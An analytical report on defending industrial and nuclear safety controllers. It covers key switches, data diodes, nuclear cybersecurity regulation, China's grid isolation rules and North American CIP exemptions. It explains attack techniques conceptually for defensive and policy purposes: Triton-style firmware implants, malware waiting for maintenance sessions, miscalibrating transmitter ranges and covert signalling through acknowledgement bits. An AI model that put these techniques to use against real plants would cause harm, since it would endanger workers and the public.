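CISA found that the malware, once implanted, accepted commands in any key position, including RUN, while the controller was in full operation. Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* reports the same finding. According to SecurityWeek, Schneider Electric said the malware controls a system remotely "as if by physical access". A technician who noticed the key in PROGRAM and turned it to RUN would have blocked further ordinary downloads, but the intruder would have kept control of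 the controller, which would now have looked secure.

The attackers had changed the firmware that was supposed to enforce the key's setting. Even a key that physically broke a circuit would not necessarily have removed the implant. According to CISA, the firmware changes existed only in working memory and disappeared when someone fully reset the device, though Cisco judged the risk of the implant being deleted to be low. A key wired to the permanent storage would have kept the original firmware intact for such a reset, but it could not have cleaned the running copy.

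The key did have one advantage over the controller's other defences, because an attacker who controlled the engineering workstation still couldn't turn it remotely. CISA judged that neither a list of approved network addresses nor, on later models, digital signatures on new programs would reliably stop such an attacker, since the workstation is on the approved list and holds the signing certificates.

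The attackers at Petro Rabigh could get around some software defences. To remove them, staff changed passwords and began to require login codes sent by text message. But the attackers had already changed the phone numbers on some accounts, so they could capture the codes.

Setting the key to RUN may not stop every attack on a Triconex controller. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes two flaws in the separate module that connects the controller to a network, and an attacker could exploit both with the key in RUN. One could disable the module, although the safety logic might continue to operate. The other could let an attacker run code on the module. Malware could remain there until someone turned the key for maintenance, then load itself into the main processor and hide the change from the engineers' software.

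The main processor would have stayed protected while the key was in RUN, but the owner could not have known that the next authorised update would let the attacker in. Schneider Electric had already fixed these flaws when Dragos reported them. Dragos thought other makers' safety controllers with add-on network modules were likely to have similar weaknesses.

### The 2026 advice on ordinary controllers

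Ordinary controllers often have a run/program switch too. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other agencies in April and updated in July, tells owners of Rockwell controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position to prevent remote modification. It says staff should move the switch to program or remote only for an update, then return it to run immediately.

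The attacks behind this advice were simpler than Triton. The attackers found controllers connected directly to the internet and used the manufacturers' programming software to reach them. They copied the control programs, then altered or deleted parts of them. At one American site, they left the working logic in place but added instructions that overrode those that kept the process within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdowns and alarms, so a system could become unsafe without alerting operators.

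A mode switch in the run position is a suitable defense against this kind of attack because the controller should refuse edits from ordinary programming software, even if its firmware merely reads the switch. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the firmware might bypass that check. The agencies don't report how the switches were set on the controllers that were attacked, so their recommendation is reasonable, but the advisory doesn't show how well the switch works. They also list disconnecting from the internet first among their immediate steps.

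Some of the Siemens controllers that the group targeted have what the agencies call "software key switching". For these, the agencies instead advise owners to turn on programming protection in the configuration software, which would "limit who can modify PLCs remotely". This is a more modest aim than preventing remote modification, and the protection fails if an attacker gets the password or bypasses the software.

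In August the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers, including safety models. The NSA and its partner agencies believe AI has dramatically cut the skill and time needed to produce such tools. They recommend protections including passwords, software updates, configured write protection, and unidirectional gateways for historian connections. AI can help an attacker look for mistakes in a password or configuration setting, but it can't do the same with a write circuit that a physical switch has opened, because the circuit contains no code.

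These attacks are no longer rare. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that some attacks forced staff to run equipment by hand or led to boil-water notices. The attackers' identity was uncertain.

### Logic that nobody can change over a network

A designer can also leave out the remote programming function. The oldest way is to build the shutdown logic from relays and fixed wiring. If the pressure contact opens, the circuit to the gas valve loses power and the valve closes. Changing the pressure limit means adjusting or replacing a part.

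A modern version uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuits carry out the logic directly. Engineers configure those circuits before the equipment goes into service. Some types of FPGA keep that configuration permanently, while others allow changes. A changeable type can be altered remotely only if a network connection reaches the part that stores the configuration.

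NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, chose FPGAs for its reactor protection system. To adjust shutdown limits and similar values, staff must first take the affected module out of service with a switch and connect a temporary cable from a maintenance workstation. During normal operation the cable is disconnected, and the workstation only receives information, through one-way connections. An intruder who controlled the workstation would have to wait for someone to connect the cable before trying to change those values.

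The owner can't correct a design error in fixed logic with a download, and may have to replace modules during an outage. Fixed logic also doesn't help if someone tampered with the equipment before delivery. Owners have to decide early whether to use it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, that leaving security until after a system is designed may mean adding external protections or redesigning the system.

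### Why keys stay in the wrong position

Yehonatan Kfir, chief technology officer of the industrial security company Radiflow, wrote after Triton that operators often leave keys in PROGRAM so that engineers can make changes remotely instead of walking to the controller. This removes the switch's protection, because an attacker can then make changes remotely too.

The usual remedy is an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller's key is in the PROGRAM position. ICS-CERT passed on Schneider Electric's advice to display this alarm, keep controllers in locked cabinets and never leave them in PROGRAM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that staff should remove the key and secure it.

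Dragos explains how to program such an alarm on a Rockwell controller. The controller's program reads the switch position and sends it to the operators' screen. The operators know whether maintenance is due, so they can question an unexpected change in the switch position before anyone loads new code. Dragos advises against adding too many alarms, because operators learn to ignore them.

The alarm is software, and Dragos accepts that an attacker might disable it. The company suggests a second alarm that sounds when the first stops running, but an intruder who controlled the firmware could presumably falsify both. Wiring a separate contact on the key directly to an alarm panel would avoid relying on the controller, as would having someone check the key on each shift.

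Even a well-run plant has to unlock its controllers sometimes. Suppose the power station unlocks the safety controller twice a year, for eight hours each time. The controller is then unlocked for 16 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.2% of the time. An attacker who broke in at a random moment and had to act at once would almost always find it locked. But malware already on the engineering workstation could wait for the next maintenance session and change the controller then.

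The staff's actions during the session therefore matter as much as its length. The FBI and its partners tell owners to review the program before they return the switch to run, because the switch will lock in whatever is there, including any malicious change. A sensible check would be to compare the program with a trusted copy kept offline, using a computer other than the suspect workstation, since malware there could display the old program while the controller ran a new one.

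### Instruments and false readings

A locked controller still acts on whatever its sensors report. If the pressure signal is wrong, an untouched program will make the wrong decision.

Modern pressure transmitters, which measure pressure and send on the reading, contain small processors. On many of them, engineers can change settings such as the measuring range by sending a digital message over the wires that carry the reading. Manufacturers commonly provide a jumper or small switch under the cover to block these changes. Here too, the jumper or switch may break a write circuit or only supply an input that the instrument's firmware checks.

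The boiler shows why the range matters. Suppose its safety transmitter covers 0 to 150 bar and sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, a common industrial signal. At the shutdown limit of 115 bar it should send

4 + 16 × 115/150 ≈ 16.3 milliamps.

If someone changes the transmitter's range to 0 to 200 bar but leaves the controller alone, the same pressure produces

4 + 16 × 115/200 = 13.2 milliamps.

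The controller still uses the old range, so it reads this as about 86 bar. It won't shut the boiler down until the real pressure reaches 115 × 200/150, or about 153 bar. The controller's key could be in RUN the whole time, and comparing its program with the trusted copy would show no difference.

Setting the transmitter's jumper would block this change, or at least make it much harder. Many plants also fit three transmitters and shut down when any two report a pressure above the limit, so two correct transmitters would still trigger a shutdown if the third gave a false reading. That helps less if an intruder can reach all three through the same maintenance system. It also doesn't help if the false value enters further along, such as in a network link to the controller. The plant has to protect the whole path from the sensor to the valve, and the controller's key protects only part of it.

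## What do nuclear regulators require?

American regulations require owners of nuclear plants to protect certain digital equipment from cyberattack, but let them propose how. No regulation requires a data diode, an air gap or a key switch on a plant's safety controllers. Those barriers appear instead in guides that describe methods the NRC will accept. The guides have still had a strong effect, and owners of existing American reactors agreed years ago to install one-way links. New reactors may not have such barriers, because a second rule, final since March 2026, lets an owner omit them if no cyberattack on the plant could cause serious harm.

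### The rule and its guides

The NRC issued the main rule, Title 10, Section 73.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), in 2009. It covers digital systems that perform or support a plant's safety, security and emergency preparedness functions. According to the agency's Office of the Inspector General, the rule requires every power reactor owner to carry out an NRC-approved cybersecurity plan (NRC OIG, 2026).

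Two documents explain how to write an acceptable plan. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) dates the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 to January 2010 and the industry's version, NEI 08-09, to April 2010. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the current edition of Regulatory Guide 5.71. The public draft of that edition, the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), states, "Regulatory guides are not NRC regulations and compliance with them is not required." An owner may use a different method if it can justify that method to the NRC.

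The disclaimer is true but can mislead, because the rule binds the owner to its approved plan. An owner who wrote a data diode into the plan can't later treat it as optional. The implementation schedules that owners agreed with the NRC also set several early milestones for the end of 2012, including a one-way device between the plant's more secure networks and the rest. Inspections of the complete programmes began in 2017, according to the NRC.

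### Which attacker the plant has to stop

The rule requires "high assurance" of protection against attacks up to and including the design basis threat. The design basis threat is the NRC's description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, whether they use guns, computers or both. The commissioners treat "high assurance" as equivalent to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", so it is less strict than it sounds.

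The public version of the design basis threat lists a cyberattack as one component. NRC orders from 2002 and 2003 added requirements on cyber vulnerabilities and the characteristics of the attack, but the agency withholds the details because they would help an attacker. Outsiders therefore can't check how skilled an intruder the operator must plan for.

In a notice proposing changes to its security rules, the NRC (2026) describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. A much older regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts owners from designing their plants to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. A plant can therefore comply fully and still face attackers more capable than those its owner planned for.

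That gap matters more for a firewall than for a diode, because the owner can judge whether a diode is one-way without knowing how skilled the attacker is.

### Finding the equipment that counts

A typical nuclear plant has hundreds of systems, and the rule doesn't cover them all. The NRC advises owners to consider what would happen if an attacker compromised each system, ignoring any protection already in place. If the result could harm a safety, security or emergency function, the agency calls the digital devices in that system critical digital assets.

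The category includes devices that support or protect the important ones, and devices that could serve as a route to them. A laptop that technicians use to program a controller falls within the rule even if it is in storage for most of the year. In 2010 the commissioners extended the rule to equipment on the electricity-generating side of the plant, such as turbine controls, where a fault could affect the nuclear reaction and force an unplanned shutdown.

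Owners then have to find every connection. The guide's suggested method is to start at the device and follow each cable to its end, checking the power supply, ventilation and fire suppression as well. If a cable runs somewhere nobody can walk, owners can use an electrical test instead. These checks can reveal a forgotten link that bypasses the plant's defences. In 2003 a worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall.

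### Five security levels and one permitted direction

Guide 5.71 sorts a plant's networks into five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, with the most important equipment at Level 4. The levels roughly follow the rings of fences and guards that the plant already has.

| Level | Physical area it roughly matches | Data exchange with the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area | Outward only |
| 3 | Protected area | Outward only |
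| 2 | Owner-controlled area | Through a device that enforces the security policy |
| 1 | Corporate offices | Through a device that enforces the security policy |
| 0 | Public area | – |

The central condition in the 2022 draft is that only "one-way data flow is allowed from Level 4 to Level 3", and the same applies from Level 3 to Level 2. A pressure reading from the reactor's safety system can therefore pass to a historian at Level 3, and then to a copy of the historian on the site's business network.

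Safety and security equipment belongs at Level 4, together with any support system whose compromise would harm it. The draft doesn't assign emergency preparedness equipment to that level. This is probably deliberate, since much of that equipment is for two-way communication.

The guide's "preferred means of implementation" at each of these boundaries is hardware that enforces the direction of data flow, with a transmitter at the higher level and a receiver at the lower one. It does not require a diode, so an owner could in principle propose a boundary that depends on software, but would have to persuade the agency that it was good enough.

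The owner should also refuse, by default, any connection that a lower-level device tries to start with critical equipment at a higher level, and allow exceptions only with a full justification and risk analysis. This fits a little awkwardly with the one-way condition, because a real diode blocks all such connections. The clause can matter only where the owner uses another kind of boundary or has kept a second route for special purposes. A plant's list of exceptions would help show how isolated it is, but the owner is unlikely to publish it.

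An air gap is acceptable too. The NRC says that cutting every digital path between a critical device and other digital equipment meets many of the rule's requirements, and suggests analogue signals as one way to do it. A current that stands for a pressure has no room for a program or a command. (This assumes that nobody sends digital messages along the same wires, which many modern transmitters allow.)

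Equipment behind a diode still needs occasional software updates. The guide lets staff bring an update in by another route if they apply several different checks to make sure that it contains no known malware and that nobody altered it on the way. A scanner can recognise malware that someone has already catalogued, but it may miss new malware that an attacker has written for one plant.

### What else the owner has to do

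The appendices to Guide 5.71 list security controls, which are protective measures such as changing default passwords, keeping logs or training staff. For each technical control, the owner has three main options: apply the control, use a substitute that protects at least as well, or show that the attack it guards against has no route to the device.

The last option gives owners a practical reason to use diodes. If a one-way link prevents an outside network from reaching a controller, the owner has less to prove about how well the controller would resist attacks from that network. The other four attack pathways still need their own controls.

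Owners shouldn't apply a security control that would interfere with the equipment's job. If encryption would slow a safety signal too much, for instance, the owner should leave it out and use another protection. Office security teams seldom face this problem, because few of their computers have to act within a fraction of a second to keep people safe.

### Messages that must not disturb a safety channel

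Nuclear engineers limited the messages that could enter a safety system before anyone wrote rules about hackers, mainly because they worried about faults. A reactor's safety system usually has several separate channels, often four, each with its own sensors and logic. If two of the four detect a dangerous condition, the reactor shuts down. This works only if the channels don't fail together, so a broken computer in one channel, or in the ordinary control system, must not be able to disrupt the other channels.

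This requirement has firmer legal backing than the security levels. The NRC's general design criteria, which are regulations, require protection and control systems to be separate and limit the connections between them. An engineering standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, applies the idea to computers by requiring that data communication between safety channels, or between safety and non-safety systems, not prevent the safety function from working.

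The NRC's staff spelled out what this means for networks in interim guidance from 2009, known as DI&C-ISG-04. An NRC report on plant data networks names it with Guide 5.71 among the guidance for digital systems. Its main points are these:

- A safety channel should be able to do its job without any information from outside.
- Nothing that arrives from outside may block or delay that job.
- The channel should accept an outside message only if the message helps it perform the safety function.
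- A separate processor should handle communications, so that the processor making safety decisions never has to stop for a handshake or wait for a reply.

Under the guidance, a workstation that engineers use to change a safety channel's settings should also be physically unable to change more than one division (a separate group of safety equipment) at a time, either because someone has unplugged its cable or because a key switch interrupts the data circuit. Disconnection by software isn't acceptable, so a key switch that only signals its position to the firmware would fail. NuScale's arrangement, with its temporary cable and out-of-service switch, fits this guidance well.

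Independence of this kind helps against attackers, but it is weaker than a one-way link. The guidance allows some messages in and relies on the communications processor and shared memory to keep bad ones from doing harm. Engineers can test how such a design handles garbled or missing data, but it is harder to be sure how it will handle a message built to exploit a flaw. The NRC also treats independence and security separately when it licenses a design. It says its reviewers look at security features inside a safety system only to make sure that they don't make the system less reliable.

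### The dispute over the EPR

In November 2009 the nuclear safety regulators of Finland, France and Britain issued a rare joint statement about the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French company Areva. Finland and France were each building one, and Britain was assessing the design. The regulators said that the original design did not meet the same principle of independence, because its control and safety systems had too many complicated connections between them.

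The regulators were concerned because the safety system exists partly to protect the plant when the control system fails. If the two exchange a great deal of data, a single fault might disable both, and the calculation that makes a serious accident look extremely unlikely no longer holds. The regulators wanted the designers either to change the design or to prove that the connections were harmless, which is very difficult with complex software. Their statement was not a finding that the reactor was dangerous.

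In Britain, the designers added a backup safety system with no computers in it and limited network traffic so that the most important safety systems could send data to less important ones but not receive data from them. The French regulator dropped its reservations in 2012 after the plant's owner provided further justification. Finland's regulator approved the overall design of the Finnish plant's control and safety systems only in 2014.

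The British change is the most relevant to isolation. Safety engineers who were mainly thinking about faults arrived at the same direction of data flow as the Biba model, from the more trusted system to the less trusted one. The change was slow to make because the reactor's design was already largely complete.

### International guidance and Canada

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, publishes non-binding security guidance for countries. It recommends a similar set of graded levels but numbers them in reverse, with Level 1 the strictest.

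The example in the IAEA's 2011 manual, *Computer Security at Nuclear Facilities*, is more exact than the American guide in specifying that no network data of any kind, not even acknowledgements, should enter Level 1 from a less protected level. This excludes TCP, even when the computer inside starts the connection, so Level 1 needs something that behaves like a diode. Level 2 may accept the acknowledgements that a protocol needs, so a firewall that lets only inside computers open connections could be enough there. The manual strongly discourages exceptions at Level 1 and rules out remote maintenance at that level.

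The IAEA replaced the manual in 2021 with a longer technical guide, which puts more weight on the functions a plant must protect. *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (Maccarone, Brulles and colleagues, 2025) quotes the agency's definition of a defensive architecture. In short, it is an arrangement of digital systems that gives each one the protection its security level requires. A system with several functions takes the level of its most important one. The NRC considered eight IAEA publications when it drafted its guidance for new reactors, so the two sets of advice have much in common.

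In Canada, the CSA Group, a standards body, publishes a standard on cybersecurity for nuclear facilities. Sandia National Laboratories include its 2021 edition, CSA N290.7:21, in their history of the field. CSA standards are voluntary, but the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission makes this one binding by writing it into the licensing basis of individual plants. This holds a Canadian owner to the standard more directly than an American owner is held to Guide 5.71, which is an optional model for the plan that the owner writes and must answer for.

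### A rule that starts from the consequences

The NRC wrote 10 CFR 73.54 with large water-cooled reactors in mind. Companies now want to build much smaller plants, some cooled by liquid metal or gas, and some of these could stay safe for a long time without pumps or operators. In 2019, Congress told the agency to write licensing rules that would suit such designs. Those rules, called Part 53, became final in March 2026. They came with their own cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110, and a guide to it, the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (Regulatory Guide 5.96).

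The new rule begins with two results that a cyberattack must not cause. The first is a release of radioactive material that would expose people off the site to more than a set dose. For a person at the site boundary, that limit is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over the worst two hours, roughly 40 times what an average American receives in a year. The second is the failure of digital equipment that the plant needs for physical security, such as alarms and door controls.

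The NRC's June 2026 draft revision of Guide 5.96 describes three stages of analysis. The owner goes on to the next stage only if an attack could still cause one of the two results.

1. **The whole facility.** The owner checks whether the plant's physical design and guards would prevent the harm whatever happened to the computers.
2. **Each function.** For any attack that the design doesn't defeat, the owner looks for passive ways to deny access, such as a data diode or a ban on wireless equipment.
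3. **Each system.** For whatever remains, the owner works out the detailed steps of an attack and adds active measures, such as monitoring and a response team.

An intruder might stop the coolant pumps at a small reactor by taking over their controls. If the owner can show that air would cool the reactor by natural circulation after a shutdown and that the fuel would stay intact, this rule doesn't require a diode for those controls. If every other attack on the plant also turned out to be harmless, the cybersecurity plan could be little more than a record of the analysis. The plant's alarm system would still need protection if intruders on foot could exploit its failure.

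The draft treats data diodes as one tool among several that "may be used" to limit how far a secure zone's network extends. For the most critical systems, the preferred design is a zone whose network boundary matches its physical boundary.

The draft doesn't count lost production as harm. If an attack makes a safety system shut the reactor down properly, that isn't an adverse impact under the draft, provided no radiological sabotage follows. The owner may well want a diode for commercial reasons, but the NRC wouldn't require one just to prevent such a shutdown.

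There are good reasons to start with protections that rely on physics. Water in a tank above a reactor flows down by gravity, without software that an attacker could compromise, so a newly discovered firewall flaw doesn't weaken the protection. Maccarone and colleagues add that designers who plan the networks together with the plant may get better security for less money, since they can still move a function or remove a connection cheaply.

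The weak point is the first-stage analysis, because an error there may lead the owner to leave out barriers that would have limited the damage. The analysis has to assume that an attacker can deliberately cause several failures at once, which ordinary safety studies often treat as too unlikely to matter. It must also consider how an attacker could affect equipment that seems to have no digital parts. In the draft's example, somebody tampers with a digital calibration tool before delivery, and staff then use it to adjust an analogue safety device. The device is left miscalibrated even though it was never on a network.

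The draft partly addresses this by requiring owners to review the analysis when they change the plant. The rule also still requires defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, against attacks that could cause either result. Whether these measures are enough will depend on how closely the NRC's reviewers question each owner's assumptions.

### The June 2026 proposal

At present, only plants licensed under Part 53 can choose to follow 73.110. In June 2026 the NRC proposed letting new applicants under the two older licensing routes also choose whichever cybersecurity rule suits their design. Existing reactors would stay under 73.54, and the agency says all of them have fully implemented their cybersecurity plans.

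The proposal would also revise Guide 5.71 for plants that stay with the older rule. The revision would cut about 19% of its controls and give owners credit for good practices that the guide doesn't mention. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists the revised text, draft DG-5085, with a release date of 23 June.

A cut of 19% could leave the one-way condition unchanged. The 2022 draft includes that condition in its description of an acceptable network design, separate from the lists of controls in the appendices. The cybersecurity part of the NRC's notice mentions neither diodes nor the direction of data. The draft revision of Guide 5.96, released the same day, still refers readers to Guide 5.71 for advice on network design. This indirect evidence suggests that the NRC plans to trim the guide's routine controls rather than abandon one-way links.

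The NRC justifies the changes partly by citing a May 2025 executive order that told it to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and to respond to credible risks. It also argues that Guide 5.71 should concentrate on safety and security, with less attention to general computer hygiene, and that reactors with different risks shouldn't all need the same protection.

The NRC proposes to rely on ordinary safety and security reports instead of a special rule that has required owners to notify it of certain cyber events since 2015. The change seems defensible because owners have used the ordinary reports and have never made a notification under the special rule. However, the special rule also covers attacks that could have caused harm but didn't. If the ordinary reports miss these attacks, the NRC will know less about how often attackers test the plants' barriers.

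Cutting "hygiene" may also be riskier than it sounds. Passwords, logs and the control of portable media protect a plant along the routes that a diode leaves open. Removing a duplicate or useless control does no harm, but removing the only check on a technician's laptop could matter a great deal. The percentage doesn't show which kind of control was removed, so a reader of the draft would have to review each deletion.

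The NRC has proposed relaxing one air gap requirement. Plant owners and reactor designers must currently keep safeguards information, which includes details of how a plant defends itself, on standalone computers. Under the proposal, staff could view it over a network while the files stay on a protected central system. The agency says that standalone computers are a heavy burden for designers and that computer security has matured since it wrote the restriction. A leak of this information wouldn't give an attacker control of plant equipment, but it could reveal which doors or cables to target.

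Although the proposal would relax some requirements, it would also make applicants under the older licensing routes consider safety and security together while they design the plant and, where possible, solve security problems through the design itself. Part 53 already requires this. A hardwired safety function or a one-way link is cheapest to include at the design stage.

### Changes to the guard force

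The same notice proposes changes to physical security, and the arguments about them are different. Tactical drills for guards would fall from four a year to two. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC argues that existing plants have mature training programmes that have consistently performed well.

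That reason doesn't apply to a plant that has never operated. The NRC raises this problem itself and asks the public whether it should limit the relaxed requirements to owners with a suitable record.

Holding fewer drills would not make a diode less effective against a remote attacker, but it could help an attacker who enters the site, because guards and locked doors protect the cabinets that hold the diodes and key switches.

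The NRC estimates in the notice that the whole package would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The package also covers drug testing, guard training and spent-fuel storage, so the estimate is of little use for judging what owners would save on cybersecurity.

Public comment on the NRC's proposed rule closed on 27 July 2026. The final rule would take effect 30 days after publication, with 180 days for compliance. Meanwhile, the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) plans to publish a framework in early 2027 that could replace all or part of a plant's programme under NEI 08-09 or Guide 5.71. The framework is aimed at new reactors and older ones undergoing major digital upgrades.

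### Remote operation

The wish to operate reactors remotely is the hardest test for the one-way barriers in these rules. Eggers and Ulrich (2025), of Idaho National Laboratory, report that some companies developing small reactors consider remote operation essential to their business models. A company with twenty small plants may not want to pay for twenty full control rooms. The nuclear industry has no experience with remote operation.

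An outward diode allows remote monitoring but blocks remote control.

The draft revision of Guide 5.96 accepts that owners may need remote access, monitoring or control. The owner must set out the conditions under which these happen and the parts of the network design that allow them. The NRC says remote access must not open a wired or wireless route that an attacker could use at any stage of a serious accident or a physical intrusion.

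Taken literally, this rules out a command link to any equipment that could play a part in either event. A remote operator might be able to change how much electricity the plant sells, for example, but not disable its emergency cooling. How much equipment can be controlled remotely depends on the first stage of the owner's analysis. If the reactor's physical design makes a serious release impossible, the owner can allow remote control of far more equipment than at a plant that depends on working pumps and valves.

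The draft classes remote operation, autonomous operation and artificial intelligence as novel technologies. For all of them, the owner has to confirm the network design through both the function analysis and the system analysis, because the facility analysis alone is not enough. According to the draft, a security monitoring centre, which watches a plant's networks for signs of attack, may also give an attacker another way in if it can send commands to the systems it watches. The owner may need to analyse that connection too.

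## Where else are one-way barriers required, and how widely are they used?

China requires a one-way barrier wherever the control side of its electricity system meets the office side. The North American grid standards don't require one, but they exempt some equipment from certain duties if it has no two-way network link to the outside. Britain and its partners recommend one-way links but don't require them. The barriers seem to be widely used where rules require them, since one Chinese power company has upgraded nearly 1,000 of them.

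### China's grid rules

China's current rules took effect on 1 January 2025, replacing a 2014 version. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued them as *电力监控系统安全防护规定* ("Provisions on the Security Protection of Power Monitoring Systems", 2024). They cover almost any computer system that monitors or controls the electricity supply, from a generator's speed control to a battery storage site.

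The rules divide these systems into a production control area (Zones I and II) and a management information area (Zones III and IV). Zone I holds the systems that monitor and control equipment in real time. Zone II holds systems that work closely with Zone I but don't control anything directly. Zone III is for analysis and operational decisions, and Zone IV is for everything else. At the power station with the boiler, the controllers would be in Zone I and the accountants' computers in Zone IV.

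The required barrier depends on which parts the connection joins.

| Connection | Required barrier |
|---|---|
| Production control area to management information area | Dedicated one-way isolation device |
| Production control area to secure access zone (for remote equipment on public networks) | Dedicated one-way isolation device |
| Zone I to Zone II, or Zone III to Zone IV | Firewall or similar |
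| Production control area to the grid's wide-area control network | Encryption and authentication device |

An intruder who reached Zone II would therefore face only a firewall on the way to Zone I. The American nuclear guide is stricter here because it calls for one-way flow at two successive boundaries.

The wide-area network is also a two-way route into the production control area, because the grid's dispatchers need to send instructions to power stations. Operators must keep this network physically separate from public ones and protect it with encryption and digital certificates. These make it hard for an outsider to forge an instruction, but they wouldn't stop someone who had taken over the dispatch centre.

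The secure access zone is for equipment that the operator can't fully protect, such as a solar farm that reports over a public mobile network or stands on a site where nobody controls physical access. In its notes on the draft rules, *《电力监控系统安全防护规定》（公开征求意见稿）修订说明*, the commission explains that the growth of renewable energy had created new ways of operating and new risks. A relay program in the zone passes readings and commands between the remote equipment and the control systems. Since this traffic goes both ways, operators presumably need a one-way device for each direction.

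Operators may buy only devices certified through a committee led by the national dispatch centre, and must keep products with wireless functions out of the production control area. An operator that fails to protect critical infrastructure can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) if it refuses to correct the problem or the failure causes harm. That is little money for a large power company, so the dispatchers' power to disconnect a dangerously insecure plant from the grid is probably a stronger deterrent.

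France has taken a similar approach to a narrower group of plants, whereas the Chinese rule applies to small wind farms as well as large coal plants. In 2014 the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published guidance that sorted industrial systems into three classes according to the harm an attack could cause. For the highest class, it called for hardware that lets data flow out to less critical networks but not back in.

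### The forward device and the reverse device

Chinese power stations use two kinds of isolation device. The forward device carries data from the production control area to the management area. The reverse device carries files the other way and is the only permitted route for data in that direction. *电力专用横向单向隔离装置安全加固中间件设计及应用* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how both work and describes software for upgrading them at Huaneng, a large Chinese power company that funded the project.

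The forward device lets the management side answer each message with a single bit that means success or failure. This small return channel, like the one in the US Navy's data pump, means the device is not a pure data diode, so the example in the IAEA's 2011 manual would exclude it from the strictest security level.

One bit can't carry an order to open a valve, but a series of bits can carry a longer message. In one power station that Ma and colleagues describe, a program on the plant side was written to receive an error code of eight one-bit replies, enough for 256 messages. The new software combines the eight replies into one bit, which indicates only whether the transfer worked.

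Malware already inside the plant could still receive a message from outside, encoded in a long series of replies. At one reply per second, a text of 1,000 characters would take a little over two hours to arrive. A pure diode would block the message entirely.

Ma and colleagues report that some forward devices installed under the earlier rules did not fully enforce the one-bit limit, and that reverse devices lacked effective controls on the types of file they accepted. Most devices also fell short of the national security standard on basics such as strong passwords and full logs. In 2021 the National Energy Administration told power companies to correct these faults.

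The reverse device needs particular care because it brings data into the plant. An upgraded version accepts only "E files", which are text files in a strictly structured format that the Chinese power industry designed. Such a file might hold tomorrow's wind forecast as a plain table of numbers, which a program can check fairly easily.

Many older programs send other kinds of file, though, and Huaneng didn't want to rewrite them all, so the new software converts any file into a valid E file on one side and restores the original on the other. Ma and colleagues argue that the conversion prevents malware from entering unchecked, but this is doubtful, because the software writes out the file's contents as text and its checks mainly show whether the contents changed on the way. A malicious file would pass those checks and arrive intact. Optional encryption might stop an outsider from slipping a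 file in, but it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the computer that does the encrypting. The conversion keeps old programs running but loses much of the protection that a strict format could provide.

### An exemption in the North American standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the CIP security standards for the grid, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to the harm their loss could do to the grid. High-impact systems belong to large control centres, while medium-impact ones include those at many big power stations and important substations.

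Some requirements apply to a medium-impact system only if it has "external routable connectivity". NERC's glossary defines this, roughly, as a two-way network connection that reaches the system from outside its protected perimeter. These requirements therefore don't apply to a system whose only outside link is an outward data diode.

FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a requirement for utilities to monitor the traffic inside their protected networks for signs of an intruder. The standard covers all high-impact systems but exempts medium-impact systems without external connectivity, according to *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

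Replacing the last two-way link at a medium-impact power station with a diode would therefore take the station's systems outside this standard, but the same change at a high-impact control centre would not. A utility that installs a diode still has other duties under CIP, because the exemption covers only requirements that depend on connectivity.

Under the exemption, an owner who installs a diode may no longer have to watch for intruders who use other routes into the plant, such as a technician's laptop, even though the diode closes only one route. A careful owner would keep the monitoring anyway.

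An old serial cable, which joins two devices directly and doesn't use network addresses, also falls outside the definition, even though it may carry commands in both directions. The owner of a station with only serial links could therefore claim the same exemption as an owner who uses diodes, despite having much weaker protection.

NERC can also change the wording. Its definition for low-impact systems once referred to a "bi-directional routable protocol connection". NERC (2016) proposed to replace this with any routable communication that crosses the site's boundary, apart from some fast signals between protective devices. An outward stream through a diode could have counted as such communication.

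FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified CIP standards and 18 modified definitions, which take effect on 1 April 2028 according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). It would be wise to check how the new wording treats one-way links before buying a diode mainly for the exemption. The term "external routable connectivity" may soon matter to smaller sites as well, because another FERC final rule (2026) concerns new protections for low-impact sites with such connectivity, including detection of malicious traffic.

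### Advice from Britain and its partners

In January 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven agencies from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which gives advice on connecting industrial systems. It describes its principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements". The American NIST guide is also voluntary for private companies and treats unidirectional gateways as one of several ways to separate networks.

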